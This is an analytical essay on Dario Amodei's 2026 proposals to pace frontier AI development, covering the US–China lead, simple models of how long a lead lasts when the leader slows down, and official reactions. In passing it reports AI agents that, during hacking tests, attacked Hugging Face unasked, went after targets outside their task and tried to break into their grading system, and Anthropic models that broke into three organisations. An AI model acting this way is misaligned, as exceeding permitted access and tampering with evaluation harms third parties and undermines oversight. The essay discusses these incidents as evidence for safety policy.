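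Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without being asked to. He warned that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

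He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Banking regulators sometimes work inside banks similarly. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, though this would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

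Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. Amodei wants companies to wait before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

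Anthropic has money at stake in this dispute. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company filed draft paperwork for a stock market listing in early June. By late November its shares were trading, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the day the second essay appeared. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the first essay for a marketing ploy. He also thinks that only Anthropic and OpenAI are at the frontier, and that a rule that slowed everyone down would help those two stay there.

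The marketing theory doesn't explain everything, because a six-week delay is expensive for a company that depends on releasing better models, and outside evaluators might find something embarrassing. But the 14-day wait is an easy promise to make, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic would accept a more burdensome one.

### Rule without enforcers

Anthropic's best argument that the winner matters (premise 6) is that powerful AI could free dictators from relying on police to watch people and soldiers to fire on them. Soldiers sometimes refuse, as in August 1991, when Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers couldn't manage alone. Better AI would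 make such a system cheaper and more thorough, and China exports the technology to other autocrats.

This is a good reason to fear powerful AI in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party, but a weaker reason for America to be first. Beijing built the system in Xinjiang with AI far less capable than today's. To read everyone's messages, a police force needs a good enough model, not necessarily the best in the world. If Chinese AI is 12 to 24 months behind, China will get the tools of automated repression that much later. An American lead would protect people in China only if it lasted indefinitely, or if Washington used it to bargain for their rights. It could do more for people in other countries, by stopping China from dominating them or from supplying their governments with these tools.

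AI enforcers would also be just as obedient to an American president, as Amodei accepts. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he includes democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse AI to seize power, and he wants democracies to rule out using it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. The Decoder reads his June essay as similarly ambivalent, treating the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

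*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the powers that Amodei expects from AI, including swarms of billions of armed drones and surveillance of everything anyone says or does, and notes that he helps the American government partly because he fears China. It objects that giving these powers to any government is risky if they are as dangerous as he thinks, and that voluntary limits may not survive a crisis or a change of president.

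The word "democracies" also overstates how widely the lead is shared. According to Alberto, two American companies hold the frontier, and the American government can tell both where they may sell. Voters in Germany or Japan would have very little influence over how either company used its power.

The case for still preferring American dominance is that Americans can remove their leaders. Rhodium Group recounts that the Democrats swept the November 2026 midterm elections and that their leaders presented the result as a rebuke to corruption around the president and to an overly powerful technology lobby. Nothing comparable can happen in China. This is a considerable advantage, but federal elections come only every two years, and a government or company with AI enforcers could do a lot between elections. Foreigners living under American dominance also couldn't vote in them.

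Many countries would rather not belong to either side. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger, but argues that a single coalition shouldn't govern risks that threaten everyone. It proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verifying frontier AI, and that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks have a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

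Such a body would probably be slow, and it couldn't inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without that country's permission. But Toda is right that a club of democracies would leave out many people whom AI could harm. It might even leave out some democracies, since Washington's chip rule of November 2026 also restricts sales to Indonesia and Brazil, two of the world's largest. China is meanwhile courting such countries. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Xi has called for an AI governance framework among the Global South and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

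### The entente delusion

Even if democracies deserve the lead, it is worth having only if they can control what they build (premise 7). Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacked Amodei's plan on this point in October 2024 and called it the "entente delusion". He argued that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. He therefore considered the strategy bad for American security, whatever one thinks of China.

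Tegmark proposes instead that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest, while continuing to build AI tools that people can control. Neither government would have to trust the other. If AGI is dangerous enough, a country is better off holding back even when its rival races, as the example with a 20% risk showed. But a rival that races alone can still cause the disaster, so anyone who accepts Tegmark's argument has to say what America should do if Beijing refuses to hold back.

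In his second essay on pacing, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the chance is fixed, as if building AI were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice."

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of AI safety and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that Anthropic's standards are anywhere near good enough for superintelligence. Anthropic says it competes at the frontier to set an example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that this also gives everyone else a reason to race to superintelligence,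 and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

The best evidence so far about controlling AI comes from incidents in 2026. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack while OpenAI was testing a larger group of them on hacking. Amodei writes that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

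Two of the world's leading developers lost control of agents during their own tests while they were months ahead of China, so their lead didn't make them careful enough. No one was hurt, Amodei calls the economic damage minimal, and the incidents are far from proof that nobody can control AGI. Anthropic could reply that the developers were also competing with each other, a pressure that the second step of Amodei's plan is meant to reduce. If so, American companies need rules for themselves at least as much as a longer lead over China.

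The incidents also suggest that Amodei gives US companies too much credit when he writes in the September essay that Chinese projects will run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon whenever he discusses China. That isn't quite fair. Amodei says that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI, and that even if they kept control, they could use it to dominate democracies, for example with drones. It makes sense to worry about both dangers. But they apply to American projects as well, and a Chinese official could make the same argument for a Chinese lead.

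### Spending a lead

If safety takes time, the length of the lead matters. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, and that if they slow down more, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of full speed, while the follower stays at full speed. The follower closes 1 − *f* months of the gap every month, so the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. At half speed, a lead of 4 months lasts 8 months, and a lead of 18 months lasts 36.

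This makes slowing down seem to gain more time than it does. In those 8 months the leader makes 4 months' worth of progress, so it ends up only 4 months behind where it would have been at full speed. A leader that uses its whole lead is delayed by *L* months in total, whether it slows down over a long period or stops completely for a shorter one.

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. To get that much time against a rival that never slows down, the United States would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is the goal set in Anthropic's 2028 paper. Such a lead may be achievable, since Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute would give a lead of one to two years. But the actual lead is about six and a half months, according to 80,000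 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of it if the other American companies waited too. If they don't, the delay would set Anthropic back somewhat against its competitors but barely reduce the American lead.

The US government would also be unlikely to give up its entire lead. If it insisted on staying at least three months ahead, a four-month lead would allow a delay of only one month.

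How the United States gets its lead also matters. Suppose American companies will be able to build a dangerous AI in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30. The Americans can wait six months before China builds it anyway. If they speed up and are ready in 12 months, their lead grows to 18 months, but even if they wait that long, the dangerous AI still arrives in month 30. It might arrive sooner, because Chinese developers could learn from the faster American progress. Only slowing China down would delay it past month 30.

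Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to work on safety. A lead gained through chip controls can provide extra time for that work, but one gained by racing can't. Racing would also require a government that has spent years trying to get ahead to stop as soon as it succeeds.

Qian doubts that people in Washington would ever feel the United States was far enough ahead, because they keep finding another Chinese advantage to worry about. Some cite Chinese researchers who have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Others cite China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips. Qian thinks such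 arguments come more from fear of losing than from evidence, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not regulating AI.

Anthropic's own language discourages using a lead to slow down. In December 2025 its representative Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible", almost word for word what Jake Sullivan had said about chips in 2022. Amodei's September essay also asks for a lead "as large as possible". A country with that goal can never slow down, because doing so would shrink its lead. The 12 to 24 months in the 2028 paper are a more useful target, but the paper doesn't commit anyone to slowing down when they reach it.

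### If the follower depends on the leader

These calculations assume that China would keep going at full speed whatever America did. That assumption would be wrong if Chinese companies get much of their progress by copying American models, since an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't stay as close as it does without American help, and that this should reassure people who think slowing down would let China win.

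Suppose a share *c* of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's recent advances. If the leader slows to a fraction *f* of full speed, the follower's speed falls to 1 − *c* + *cf*. The gap then closes by (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*) months each month, so the leader can delay its progress by a total of *L*/(1 − *c*) months before the follower catches up. The table compares a follower that copies nothing with one that gets half its progress from copying.

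| Lead in months | No copying: lead lasts at half speed | No copying: total delay | Half from copying: lead lasts at half speed | Half from copying: total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 6.5 | 13 | 6.5 | 26 | 13 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 48 | 24 |
| 18 | 36 | 18 | 72 | 36 |

With a lead of six and a half months, the United States could get Amodei's extra year if about 46% of China's progress came from copying. If all of China's progress came from copying, China would stay six and a half months behind no matter how slowly the United States went, and an agreement among American companies would be enough to slow the whole world.

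The newsletter mtslive argues in *America First* that American companies might be able to slow the frontier on their own without losing their lead, but admits that this is speculation. Nobody knows how much of each new foreign model depends on what American companies have made public, and the newsletter suggests measuring it.

Amodei wants to stop the copying, which would help the leader even more. If half of China's progress came from copying, stopping it entirely would halve China's speed. America could then also slow to half speed and keep its entire lead. This is a good argument for combining a slowdown with measures against distillation. But Chinese developers who could no longer copy would put more effort into their own research, so their speed might fall by less than half, or later recover.

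Amodei's rules would limit the use of AI to improve AI, but a Chinese company that ignored them might even move at twice today's full speed. If American companies were moving at half speed, a four-month lead would then last less than three months, and an 18-month lead would last a year. Rhodium Group also concludes from Amodei's argument that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States cannot accept one unless something slows China down at the same time.

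The newsletter also suggests that companies could delay releasing new abilities to the public while continuing to develop them internally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave Amodei a similar response: research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold what they developed. Delaying releases would make copying harder and protect the public from misuse. It would do little about loss of control, which can happen before release, as it did when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. It could also make the Chinese government more nervous by hiding the real size of the American lead.

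### What Washington and Beijing did

Amodei's competitors backed him quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said pacing had been a main topic at his company for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, who can report how fast the company is going but don't slow it down. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman and Musk hadn't endorsed the whole plan, and that companies including Musk's were still raising huge sums to build AI faster.

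The American government refused to slow AI development. On 14 September Trump said that calls for it to do so were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Altman tried flattery: "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." Bessent also remained opposed to a pause.

The two sides disagree less about China itself. In his essay, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he and Trump both want to stop China from catching up. But Amodei wants to use some of the US lead to make AI safer, while Trump talks only about winning.

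Trump was more lenient than Amodei on chips, since he had let Nvidia sell China the H200 while Amodei wanted to block such sales. Part of the reason is that Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. Officials have to weigh AI against everything else they want from Beijing, which makes it harder to widen the lead than Amodei's essay suggests.

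The administration has assigned the Super Intelligence Force to study AI's risks, with a report due in early 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, has already dismissed a pause, so the report seems more likely to recommend protection against particular dangers than a slowdown.

Chinese officials and state media also objected. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A senior security official wrote that "certain nations" were using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

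Officials and state media had noticed a real difficulty with the proposal, though they might have said much the same about any American proposal. It asks China to cooperate on slowing down while the United States does all it can to keep China behind. Anthropic maintains that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Such a lead may well persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it could also make Beijing less willing to agree to anything, because an agreement that slowed both countries equally would preserve the lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the follower keeps racing at levels of danger where the leader would have stopped.

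After Trump and Xi met in late September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. Beijing's statement calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. An incident channel requires very little of either side, but it could be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese company, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. However, neither government would learn from the channel how fast the other's laboratories were moving, so it couldn't support an agreement to slow down.

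In November Trump went to Shenzhen to meet Xi again. A few days before the trip, the Commerce Department published its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The administration had tightened the controls and opened talks with Beijing, much as Amodei wanted, but it still rejected the slowdown he wanted those steps to make possible.
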